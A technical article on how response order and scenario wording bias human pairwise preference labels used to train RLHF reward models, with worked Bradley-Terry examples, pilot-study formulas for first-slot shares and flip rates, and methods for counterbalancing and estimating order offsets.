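# Counterbalancing, multiple wordings and consistency filtering in human preference data

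## How order and wording enter a pairwise label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between responses. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a pairwise label. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model.

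On moral questions, order and wording can affect an annotator's choice, as well as the content of the responses. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by which response appeared first on the screen or which scenario the annotator read beforehand. A wording effect, which psychologists also call a framing effect, is a change in judgment caused by describing the same scenario in different words. If either effect influences the labels, a reward model can reproduce it as though it were something people value.

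### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend has plagiarized part of an essay, and asks whether to report it. Response A advises reporting the friend, and response B advises talking to her first. The user might stress loyalty: "My close friend copied part of her essay. She trusts me, and I don't want to betray her. Should I report it?" Or the user might stress fairness: "My close friend copied part of her essay. The other students wrote their own, and this isn't fair to them. Should I report it?" The act, the friendship and the two responses are the same in both versions.

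An annotator who receives this pair usually marks a point on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. Developers then commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal, with one response chosen and the other rejected, so a slight preference for A produces the same label as a strong one. The label is also relative, so A can be marked as better than B even when both are bad advice.

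A training example in this format contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not where each response appeared on screen. Unless the data team logs position separately, the information needed to detect an order effect is lost at this step, and outsiders can seldom recover it. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

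The reward model turns these choices into scores. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and to its independent rediscovery by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

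P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the score difference is 1, the odds of choosing A are e to the power 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the probability is about 73%. Adding 10 to both scores does not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

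Training adjusts the reward model to lower a penalty, which Lambert gives as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 for a label that favors A and 1.31 for a label that favors B. Over many labels on the same pair, the average penalty is lowest when the gap between the scores equals the log-odds of the observed choices. If 73% of the labels favor A, the best-fitting gap is 1, regardless of why annotators chose A.

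### A working model of one choice

Because log-odds add, the formula has room for influences other than the responses themselves. Statisticians have long used this to handle home advantage in sport and the first move in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes out a 1977 extension by Davidson and Beaver, in which a player's log-odds of winning rise by a fixed amount with the white pieces and fall by the same amount with the black. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) likewise describes an added constant as the typical treatment of order. The same device, with one more term for wording, gives a working model of the annotator's choice:

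- log-odds of choosing A = d + δ + f, when A comes first
- log-odds of choosing A = d − δ + f, when A comes second

Here d is the preference strength, the log-odds of choosing A when order and wording have no influence. The order offset δ is the amount that coming first adds to a response's log-odds. A's log-odds rise by δ when A comes first and fall by δ when B does, so the two orders differ by 2δ. The wording offset f is the amount that a given wording adds to A's log-odds, and it can be negative.

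For the plagiarism question, we would expect f to be positive under the fairness wording and negative under the loyalty wording. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013), 142 online workers wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, and then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report various offenses. For cheating on a final exam, the closest item to plagiarism, the average was 4.27 after the fairness essays and 3.37 after the loyalty essays. A replication with 151 people gave 3.76 and 3.38, a difference that was not statistically significant, although willingness to report across all seven offenses was again higher in the fairness group. The experiments provide evidence about the sign of f but little about its size, because the essays changed what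 participants had just been thinking about, not how the offenses were described.

To illustrate the effect of the offsets with invented values, let d = 0.5, so that 62% of choices would go to A if order and wording had no influence. Let δ = 0.3, and let f be 0.4 for the fairness wording and −0.4 for the loyalty wording.

| | A comes first | A comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness wording | log-odds 1.2, or 77% choose A | log-odds 0.6, or 65% choose A |
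| Loyalty wording | log-odds 0.4, or 60% choose A | log-odds −0.2, or 45% choose A |

The same people, with the same underlying preference, favor reporting by a wide margin in one cell and oppose it in another. The offsets change the result this much only because d is small. With no wording effect, moving A from second place to first raises its share from 43% to 57% when d = 0, but only from about 94% to 96% when d = 3. Order and wording therefore matter most on close calls, and contested moral questions are often close calls.

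The two offsets affect the reward model in different ways. A reward model usually scores each response separately, using only the text of the prompt and that response, so an order offset can bias its scores only if screen position correlates with content. This can easily happen by accident. If the labeling tool always puts the newer language model's response first, and the newer model more often advises reporting, the reward model learns to score that advice higher partly because it was shown first. A wording offset can bias the scores without such a correlation, because the prompt is part of the input. A dataset that contains only the fairness wording teaches a gap of d + f, and the two terms can't be separated using that data. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, that a single reward score also absorbs the effects of the interface annotators used and whatever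 the framing of the comparison nudged them toward.

The working model is a simplification. It has no term for the preceding scenario or for ties. It treats δ as the same for every pair, which may be false even in chess. Glickman argues that stronger players may gain more from playing white, though he calls his evidence from 11,802 decisive games less than conclusive. Annotators may also differ in how much position sways them, and order may matter more under one wording than another. The model treats whatever d, δ and f leave unexplained as chance. This assumption calls for caution because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that shifts in an annotator's state during the work systematically distort labels.

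### Chance, systematic effects and disagreement

People who work with preference data often use the word "noise" for three different things.

A pairwise label depends partly on chance, because the same annotator, shown the same pair on another day, sometimes picks the other response. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people repeatedly over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own more frequent answer about 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs and at least 99% of the time on uncontroversial ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found that answers to a repeated pair changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more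 often on pairs that participants found difficult.

Those figures probably overstate how often answers change purely by chance. Both teams shuffled which patient appeared on the left between repetitions, so the changes include any order effect. Some participants may also have reconsidered, and Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes of that kind but ignore those caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. Other participants may have had no view to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on whether RLHF labels reflect preferences at all, report that one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a forced choice between two such exchanges, d would be close to zero, and even a small order offset could determine which one the annotator picked.

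Order and wording effects shift votes in a consistent direction. When annotators share a positive δ, the option shown first gains votes on every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the usual statistical treatment of variable choices does not separate variation that comes from surface wording or presentation order from variation that comes from weighing legitimate considerations. An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, or may instead have seen A first 75% of the time.

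Labels also reflect real disagreement between people. Some annotators think plagiarism should be reported, others think a friend deserves a warning, and both groups would say so in any order and under any reasonable wording. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews language processing research that treats such disagreement as a possible sign of ambiguity, differing interpretations or plural values, and notes that standard pipelines still fit a reward model to the pooled judgments. On one controversial pair in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the answers split 53% to 47%, a log-odds of about 0.1, which looks like indifference. Yet participants gave their own usual answer to that pair about 86% of the time, which for a single person corresponds to log-odds of roughly 1.8. Part of that figure comes from the measure itself, since a person's more frequent answer always makes up at least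 half of their answers. Even so, a group in which most people lean clearly one way or the other can produce a pooled d close to zero.

Averaging over more labels removes only the chance variation. If the true share for A is 62%, then 100 independent labels will typically miss it by about 5 percentage points and 10,000 labels by about half a point. But if all 10,000 annotators read the fairness wording with A in first place, the average settles near 77%, and more labels of the same kind only estimate that wrong figure more precisely. An order effect cancels when the labels being averaged cover both orders in equal numbers, which depends on how the team assigned the pairs, not on the sample size. Disagreement between annotators does not cancel. With enough labels, the average accurately measures how they split, but it doesn't show which side is right or whether one score should stand for both.

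### Where the four remedies act

A data team assigning pairs to annotators can randomize which response comes first, which makes the two orders equally frequent only on average, or counterbalance, which makes them equally frequent by design. It can also use multi-framing, which means collecting judgments on one scenario under several wordings meant to be equivalent, so that the f of a single wording is not mistaken for part of d. When selecting labels for training, the team can apply a consistency filter, which discards judgments, pairs or annotators whose answers change across orders, wordings or repetitions. During training, it can use swap augmentation, which adds a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. This matters for reward models that read both responses together.

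## Measuring order and wording effects in a pilot

Before paying for a full dataset, a data team can run a pilot, a small labeling round with the same interface, instructions and kind of annotator as the main one. The team can then replace the working model's invented offsets with estimates from the pilot. To measure order effects, the team counts how often annotators choose the response in the first slot. It also asks them to judge some pairs again, either with the responses swapped or exactly as before. For both methods, the team needs to log who made each judgment, which response came first, which wording the annotator read and which scenario preceded the judgment.

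### Counting choices by slot

The first-slot share is the proportion of judgments in which the annotator chose the response shown first. To measure it, the team shows each pair in one order to half of the annotators and in the reverse order to the other half, then counts choices by position instead of by response. If the scale allows ties, the team should decide beforehand how to count them.

Suppose annotators choose A with probability p1 when A comes first and with probability p2 when A comes second. In half of the judgments A occupies the first slot and wins with probability p1. In the other half B occupies it and wins with probability 1 − p2. Therefore

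first-slot share = ½ p1 + ½ (1 − p2) = ½ + ½ (p1 − p2).

If order has no influence, p1 equals p2 and the first-slot share is 50%, however strongly people prefer A. With d = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, A's log-odds are 0.9 when it appears first and 0.1 when it appears second, so p1 = 0.711, p2 = 0.525 and the first-slot share is 59.3%. Given p1 and p2, δ is half the difference between their log-odds, and d is the average of the two.

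For a pilot with many pairs, the team can estimate δ in a single regression that includes display order as a variable. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting position bias in language models that judge responses, notes that whether the data can identify an order effect then depends on how the comparisons were designed. If A always came first, no statistical method can separate d from δ.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset with this problem. Nvidia collected the human preferences through the labeling company Scale AI. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses, and the team averaged the three most similar judgments. Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest averaged to no preference. Response 2 therefore won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner. The dataset has roughly 7,100 such tasks, so chance alone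 is unlikely to explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Stronger language models may have produced more of the responses in the second slot, or annotators may have favored what they read last. Annotators also rated the helpfulness of each response separately, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out an order effect, since annotators could see both responses while rating. The lean toward Response 2 was most marked among slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%), where an order effect would show most, but a small difference in quality could produce the same pattern. The team could have distinguished between the two explanations by showing each pair in both orders.

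A first-slot share of exactly 50% can also mislead, because the share is informative only if it uses the order the annotator saw. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time across 27,734 pairs. But the team took existing labels from three public datasets and randomly assigned the A and B positions afterward, which pushes the share to 50% whether or not the original annotators favored one position. The three language models in the study did judge the pairs in the new order, and they chose the second response 52% to 61% of the time.

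Pairs of identical responses offer a more direct estimate. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used them as attention checks in a task where people rated how similar two responses were, and annotators gave 46 of the 48 identical pairs the top rating. In a pilot that forces a choice, the two responses in an identical pair don't differ in content, so the share of choices that go to the first response estimates σ(δ), which is about 60% when δ = 0.4. However, annotators who notice that the responses are identical may click the nearest button, which is weak evidence of how they treat real pairs.

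### Asking the same annotator again

The flip rate is the share of repeated pairs on which the same annotator picks a different response the second time. A team that wants to use it to study order needs two versions. The exchanged flip rate comes from repeats in which the responses have switched places, and the unchanged flip rate comes from repeats in which everything stays as it was. The procedure is as follows:

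1. Select the pairs to repeat, including some close calls and some easy ones.
2. Show A first in half of the initial judgments and B first in the other half.
3. Decide at random whether each annotator's repeat of a pair will be exchanged or unchanged.
4. Leave the same delay before both kinds of repeat.
5. Compare responses, not positions. An annotator who chose the left response both times in an exchanged repeat has flipped.

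People sometimes change their answers even when a pair is repeated unchanged, so treating every flip in the exchanged repeats as an order effect overstates that effect. The pilot also needs unchanged repeats to measure how often people change their answers anyway.

The gap between the two rates has a simple formula if the two answers are independent, meaning that the first answer has no influence on the second once the pair and its order are fixed. In an exchanged repeat, the annotator flips by choosing A when it comes first and B when A comes second, or the reverse:

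exchanged flip rate = p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2.

In an unchanged repeat with A first, the chance of a flip is 2p1(1 − p1), since the annotator can choose A then B, or B then A. With A second it is 2p2(1 − p2). Averaging the two gives

average unchanged flip rate = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2).

Subtracting the unchanged rate from the exchanged rate cancels the single p1 and p2 terms and leaves

p1² − 2p1p2 + p2² = (p1 − p2)².

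The table applies these formulas to a pair with d = 0.5. The differences use unrounded rates.

| Order offset δ | First-slot share | Unchanged flip rate | Exchanged flip rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 54.7% | 46.6% | 47.5% | 0.9 points |
| 0.4 | 59.3% | 45.5% | 48.9% | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 68.0% | 41.3% | 54.3% | 13.0 points |

At δ = 0.4, annotators flip on almost half of the exchanged repeats. This rate alone doesn't show that order dominates their judgment, because order accounts for only about 3.5 percentage points of it and chance for the remaining 45.5. With no order effect, they would still flip 47% of the time, because the preference for A is weak.

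A low exchanged flip rate can be just as misleading. If d = 3 and δ is still 0.4, the rate is only 9.7%. A pilot of easy pairs will therefore look consistent even if the same annotators would be swayed on a contested moral question.

The formula describes one annotator and one pair. Over a whole pilot, the gap equals the average of (p1 − p2)² across annotators and pairs, and its square root gives the typical size of the shift. The team can't calculate the expected flip rate from pooled votes because those also reflect disagreement between people. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the near-even split on one kidney pair would suggest a flip rate of about half, but the stability of individual answers implies at most about a quarter.

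### How many judgments a pilot needs

A pilot needs about 2,200 judgments to distinguish a first-slot share of 53% from 50%. This assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no order effect and an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 53%. Detecting a share of 55% takes about 780 judgments, while detecting 51% takes nearly 20,000.

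These figures hold only if every judgment is independent. If some annotators lean toward the first slot and others toward the second, 110 judgments from one person carry less information than one judgment from each of 110 people. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per annotator and ρ is the correlation between first-slot choices by the same annotator. With m = 110 and a correlation of just 0.01, the requirement rises from 2,200 judgments to about 4,600. Recruiting more annotators is usually better than asking each one for more judgments.

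Detecting an order effect through flip rates takes far more data than detecting it through the first-slot share. In the example with δ = 0.4, about 225 judgments are enough to detect the first-slot share of 59.3%. Detecting the gap between flip rates of 45.5% and 48.9% takes about 3,300 repeated pairs of each kind, or about 13,000 judgments in total. The gap is hard to detect because it is the square of the shift in the probability of choosing A, so a shift of 0.19 becomes a difference of only 0.035 in the flip rate. Repeats also use money that could pay for labels on new pairs.

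They are still worth having because the first-slot share can miss an order effect. Suppose half of the annotators have δ = 0.4 and the other half have δ = −0.4, perhaps because some settle on the first acceptable answer while others best remember the last one they read. The two leans cancel, so the first-slot share is 50%. The difference in flip rates is still 3.5 points, because squaring removes the sign. A simpler check is to calculate the first-slot share for each annotator separately. With 100 judgments per person, chance moves this share by about 5 points in either direction, so a share of 59% for one annotator is weak evidence, but a pilot in which many annotators are near 59% or 41% suggests opposing leans.

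### Memory and the gap between repeats

The formula assumes that annotators judge a repeated pair afresh. Someone who recognizes the pair may repeat their earlier answer to appear consistent, which makes annotators look more stable than they are and hides part of the order effect. If this happens on half of the repeats, the flip rates in the example fall from 48.9% and 45.5% to 24.5% and 22.7%, and the gap between them falls from 3.5 points to 1.7.

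Unequal memory causes a worse problem, because annotators may recognize an unchanged pair more easily than an exchanged one. Suppose there is no order effect, d is 0.5, and annotators repeat a remembered answer on 20% of unchanged repeats but 10% of exchanged ones. The flip rates are then 37.6% and 42.3%, a false gap of 4.7 points, which is larger than the real gap produced by δ = 0.4. Annotators who remember a position instead of a response ("I picked the one on the left") widen the gap further, since they flip whenever the responses change places.

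The team can reduce these problems by putting many other pairs between the two judgments within a session, or by waiting several days between sessions. Keswani and colleagues left about 45 hours between sessions on average, and in each session mixed the repeated pairs into a set of 60 comparisons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, waited six to eight days and replaced the names of the people in each scenario with others of the same gender, ethnicity and length. A team could change an equally trivial detail in a chatbot prompt, though any edit risks introducing a wording effect.

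Longer gaps give people more time to drop out and to reconsider, so more of the flips may be genuine changes of mind. Of the 1,227 participants who remained after attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stay may be more careful than the annotators who will label the main dataset. Equal delays ensure that reconsideration affects both flip rates alike, but even a long delay doesn't guarantee that people have forgotten.

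### Applying the same method to wording

To measure a wording effect, the team keeps the order of the responses fixed and changes the description of the scenario. It can give one group the fairness version of the plagiarism question and another group the loyalty version, then compare the share of each group that chooses A. If d = 0.5, the wording offset f is 0.4 in one version and −0.4 in the other, and order has no influence, the shares are 71.1% and 52.5%. About 100 people per group are enough to detect that difference, and nobody has to judge the pair twice.

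Like the first-slot share, the comparison between groups measures the average shift but misses shifts that go in opposite directions for different people. Repeats can detect those. The flip rate between two wordings exceeds the average flip rate when the wording is unchanged by the square of the difference in A's probability between the two wordings. The derivation is the same as for the two orders.

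Pooling results across scenarios takes more care for wording than for order. Every pair has a first slot, but no wording favors "response A" in every scenario. Before looking at the data, the team must write down which response it expects each wording to favor in each scenario. Otherwise a shift toward reporting in the plagiarism scenario may cancel a shift away from reporting in another.

A pilot should also change order and wording one at a time, because changing both together could show a large effect or almost none with the same annotators. In the earlier example with δ = 0.3 and wording offsets of 0.4 and −0.4, an annotator chooses A 77% of the time with A first under the fairness wording and 45% of the time with A second under the loyalty wording. Switching between these conditions on a repeat adds about 10 percentage points to the flip rate. Switching between A first under the loyalty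 wording (60%) and A second under the fairness wording (65%) adds only 0.2 points, because the order and wording effects almost cancel.

### How often people change their answers

Published measurements give some idea of what to expect, but most cover only part of this design. The largest test with swapped responses is in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers judged pairs of answers on their phones and could declare a tie. The study showed each model equally often in each slot and repeated 10% of the comparisons, about 2,000 in all, with the answers swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of the repeats, and annotators did not particularly favor either slot.

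Watts and colleagues conclude that position bias was very low. Because the slots were balanced, their first-slot result is more informative than the HelpSteer2 figures. Their consistency figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each verdict was a majority vote of three annotators, which varies less than one annotator's choice. If each annotator chose A 90% of the time, a single annotator would flip on 18% of repeats, while the majority verdict would flip on only about 5%. The study also didn't repeat any comparisons unchanged as a baseline. Its questions concerned health, finance and local culture, and many comparisons were between strong and weak models, so the better answer may have been obvious.

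Individual annotators can be much less consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same response pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called a response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The sample is small, and even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Large datasets can provide a rough substitute for planned repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searches two of them, PRISM and PluriHarms, for conflicting scores from the same annotator on similar items.

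For moral judgments, the closest thing to a flip rate for unchanged questions comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. They asked 288 people in Britain and the United States about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated the act from 1, "definitely should do it", to 7, "definitely should not do it", and rated it again about a week later. Each person saw the scenarios in the same order both times, so a change in the preceding scenario can't explain differences between their two ratings.

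People gave a different rating 49% of the time, but most of the changes were small. In 14% of cases they switched between favoring the act and opposing it, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about killing a patient for transplant organs to 20% for one involving gas. Another 11% of ratings moved to or from the neutral midpoint. The flip rate is therefore 14% if the team counts only reversals, 25% if it also counts moves to or from neutral, and 49% if it counts every change.

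These participants rated one act at a time, whereas annotators compare two responses. The kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues are closer to preference labeling, but they measure how often people depart from their more frequent answer, so their figures must be converted before being compared with a flip rate. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 departs from that answer 20% of the time, but two of that person's answers drawn at random will differ 36% of the time. A team that compares its flip rate with the unconverted 10% to 20% from these studies will think its annotators are unusually erratic.

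Both teams shuffled the patients' positions, so about half of the repeats should have swapped the patients and the other half should have kept them in place. If the teams recorded those positions, both flip rates for moral choices could be calculated from their data, although the order of the patients' features also changed.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain these flips. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, which based its results on the 52 participants who answered at least 300 questions, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the most evenly split pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Answers were also less stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority. Keswani and colleagues trained a preference model for each person, and the error rate was 16 percentage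 points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted between sessions than for people who were stable in both respects.

A team should read its pilot results against these baselines. Suppose annotators reverse their choice on 20% of the moral pairs when the two responses swap positions. That figure alone is not evidence of an order effect, because people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study reversed their judgments on some dilemmas nearly that often with no change in order. If the same annotators also reverse 20% of their choices on unchanged repeats, order explains none of the reversals. If they reverse only 14%, the 6-point gap implies that swapping positions typically changes a response's chance of being chosen by about 24 percentage points.

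## Assigning the order of responses and of scenarios

After the pilot, the team has to decide which response each annotator will see first in the main dataset. It should balance the orders even if the pilot found no order effect, because a pilot of a few hundred judgments can miss a small effect and balancing takes almost no extra work. The team also has to choose the order in which each annotator reads the scenarios, because one scenario can affect how an annotator judges the next, and swapping the responses doesn't correct for that.

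### Four ways to order the responses

The simplest procedure is to draw the order at random, independently for every judgment. The labeling tool doesn't have to store past assignments, and nobody needs to know in advance how many people will judge each pair. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) drew a new order for every call to a language-model judge, after measuring the effect of order over 15,000 rankings of five responses each. The response in a given position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on the position, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect.

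Choosing the order at random for each judgment balances the two orders only on average. If four people judge the same pair, there is a 37.5% chance that two see each order and a 12.5% chance that all four see the same one. Over 10,000 judgments, the split will rarely be more than a percentage point from even. Independent randomization is therefore a good default for a large dataset that the team will analyze only as a whole.

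Balanced blocks work better than independent randomization when there are few judgments. In a block of four judgments on one pair, the tool shows A first twice and B first twice, in a random sequence. How much this helps depends on the order offset. With d = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, independent randomization needs about 4% more judgments than balanced blocks to estimate A's share equally precisely. With δ = 1.5, it needs about 60% more. Blocks also keep the order close to balanced if a team stops early or reports results for a small topic. If each pair receives only one judgment, the team can form blocks from similar pairs, such as those in which the same two language models answer questions about loyalty.

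If a labeling tool can only serve fixed lists, the team can make a second version of the list with every pair reversed and assign half of the annotators to each version, as in the pilot. Each group then sees a given pair in only one order, so if the second version goes to annotators recruited a week later or in another country, differences between the groups will look like an order effect. The team should therefore assign annotators to versions at random. It should also mix the orders within each version, so that no annotator always sees the newer model's response first. Even then, if only five people judge a pair in each version, the two groups may differ because they hold different views about plagiarism.

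Showing both orders to the same annotator avoids that problem. But it doubles the cost of each pair, and annotators may remember their earlier answer, as in the pilot, so it suits an audit sample or a few contested moral questions better than a whole dataset. The team also has to decide what to do when the two answers disagree, and discarding the pair is only one option.

### Recording what the annotator saw

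These procedures are of little use to an auditor unless the data file records the result. Each response needs a permanent identifier, and for each judgment the file should record which identifier appeared first and which one the annotator chose. An entry of only "left" becomes meaningless once someone re-sorts the columns. The tool should also log the order it displayed, not just the order the assignment script specified, because a software bug could make them differ.

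The file should never keep the preferred response in a fixed slot. If the winner is always in the first column, a later user who mistakes columns for screen positions will calculate a first-slot share of 100%, and a reward model that reads both responses together can learn to pick whichever comes first. Shuffling the columns afterward hides the problem but doesn't recover the order that annotators saw. Training software often uses one column for chosen responses and another for rejected ones, and the team can generate a file in that format from the original records as long as it keeps them.

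### What balancing does to the estimate

When half of the judgments show A first, the average probability of choosing A is

½[σ(d + δ) + σ(d − δ)].

This average is above 50% whenever d is positive, however large the order offset is. Because σ(d − δ) equals 1 − σ(δ − d), the two terms in the brackets add up to more than 1 when d + δ is greater than δ − d, that is, when d is greater than zero. With enough balanced judgments on a pair, the majority will favor the response that people prefer.

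The average understates how strongly they prefer A. The order offset raises A's log-odds in one order by as much as it lowers them in the other, but the probability of choosing A doesn't change by equal amounts, because σ flattens as it approaches 0 or 1. With d = 0.5 and no order effect, 62.2% of choices go to A. The table shows what happens to the same preference when the team balances the orders.

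| Order offset δ | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.30 |

At δ = 0.4, balancing has a negligible effect on the gap between the scores. At δ = 1.5, a scalar reward model that fits the balanced labels learns a gap of only 0.30 when the preference strength d is 0.5. The gap shrinks by the largest proportion for close calls. For small d, balancing multiplies it by roughly 4σ(δ)(1 − σ(δ)), which is 0.96 at δ = 0.4 and 0.60 at δ = 1.5. For a strong preference of d = 3, about 74% of the gap remains even at δ = 1.5.

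The shrinkage matters most when order affects some topics more than others, because two equally strong preferences then end up with different reward gaps. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer favored the last option, and that order swayed them much more on human-preference datasets than on factual ones. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which people's answers to opinion questions were more sensitive to wording and order than their answers to factual questions. If the same is true of preference labels, a reward model trained on balanced data will understate preferences about moral questions more than preferences about factual accuracy.

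Balancing removes first-slot bias from the average, but individual labels can still be wrong. For a pair with d = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, 73% of annotators who see A second choose B, although the preference favors A. If annotators share a positive δ, the amount by which the pilot's first-slot share exceeds 50% is a lower limit on the share of labels that order changed. For the same d, that limit is about 9% of labels at δ = 0.4 and 31% at δ = 1.5.

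These errors do limited harm to a scalar reward model if many pairs contrast similar advice, because training averages over them. They do more harm if a type of dilemma appears only a few times. They also limit how well any reward model can score on a test set made of single labels. For the pair with δ = 1.5, a reward model that correctly favors A agrees with only 57.5% of the labels.

A label that depends on order may still reflect the content of the responses. *Tampered ML* (2026) had language models choose between an original machine learning research design and a version with a deliberately inserted flaw. The models often picked the original in only one of the two orders. When this happened, the reasons given for the correct answer identified the flaw 92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. This fits the working model, in which a real preference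 and an order offset both contribute to the choice. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from language models and their stated reasons may not be what determined their answers. Order also affected some models' confidence when they chose correctly both times. If people behave similarly, order could change an annotator's rating from "much better" to "slightly better" without changing which response they choose.

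### Estimating the order offset instead

The alternative is to estimate δ and remove it. The 1977 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Davidson and Beaver does this with one additional parameter. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give the probability that item i, shown first, beats item j as

P(i beats j) = exp(λ_i) / [exp(λ_i) + exp(λ_j + γ)],

where λ_i and λ_j are the scores of the two items. The log-odds are λ_i − λ_j − γ, so γ is the order offset with its sign reversed. A positive γ means that coming first is a disadvantage. Software differs on this point. CRAN's *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, the manual for an add-on to the statistical language R, uses baseball as an example and has a column with 1 for the home team and 0 for the visitors. A team that enters 1 for the response shown first and 0 for the other gets a coefficient with the same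 sign as δ.

This method avoids the shrinkage because it averages log-odds instead of probabilities. In the example with δ = 1.5, A wins 88.1% of the time when first and 26.9% when second, which correspond to log-odds of 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, the true d, and half their difference is 1.5, the true δ.

Real datasets rarely have enough judgments to do this separately for each pair. If all three annotators of a pair choose A, for example, the observed log-odds are infinite. The usual model therefore estimates one δ for the whole dataset while giving each response its own score. Mattos and Ramos use a Bayesian version, in which prior assumptions about plausible values keep the estimates finite even when annotators are unanimous. If most responses appear in only one comparison, the team could instead put δ into the reward model's training loss, adding it to the score difference when the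 chosen response came first and subtracting it when the chosen response came second. Training would then estimate δ along with the reward model's other parameters, and the team would leave δ out when scoring new responses.

The statistical model should also account for repeated judgments by the same person. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews ways to do this and argues that treating these judgments as dependent is more realistic. Mattos and Ramos include a term that lets people differ in how they value each item, and note that one model can combine it with ties and an order effect. That term doesn't capture differences in how order affects people, so if the pilot suggests that some annotators favor the first response and others the second, the team needs a separate order effect for each annotator.

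A constant δ also fails if the order effect depends on the responses. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked language models to compare résumés and to choose between colors. The models favored the first option when all the options were of high quality, and later options when quality was lower. Suppose δ is 0.4 for good responses and −0.4 for poor ones. If a dataset had equal numbers of both, the estimate of a constant δ would be close to zero. If most of the responses were good, the estimate would be positive, and using it to correct for order would shift the results for poor responses in the wrong direction.

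Balanced orders limit the damage from such mistakes. Suppose a poor pair has d = 0.5 and a true δ of −0.4, but the team corrects for a δ of 0.4. If A always came first, the observed log-odds are 0.1 and the corrected estimate is −0.3, which favors the wrong response. If the orders were balanced, the estimate has the right sign whatever δ the team assumes. Balancing first and then deciding whether to estimate δ is therefore safer than relying on a correction alone.

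It is not clear whether people's order effects change direction in the same way. Yin and colleagues say the failure modes they found are not documented in human decision-making, but this doesn't mean people lack them. The annotators in the study by Watts and colleagues favored neither slot overall, which could happen if they leaned one way on good answers and the other way on poor ones. A team can check by having other people rate the quality of the responses, then calculating the first-slot share separately for good and poor pairs. Each group needs as many judgments as a whole pilot.

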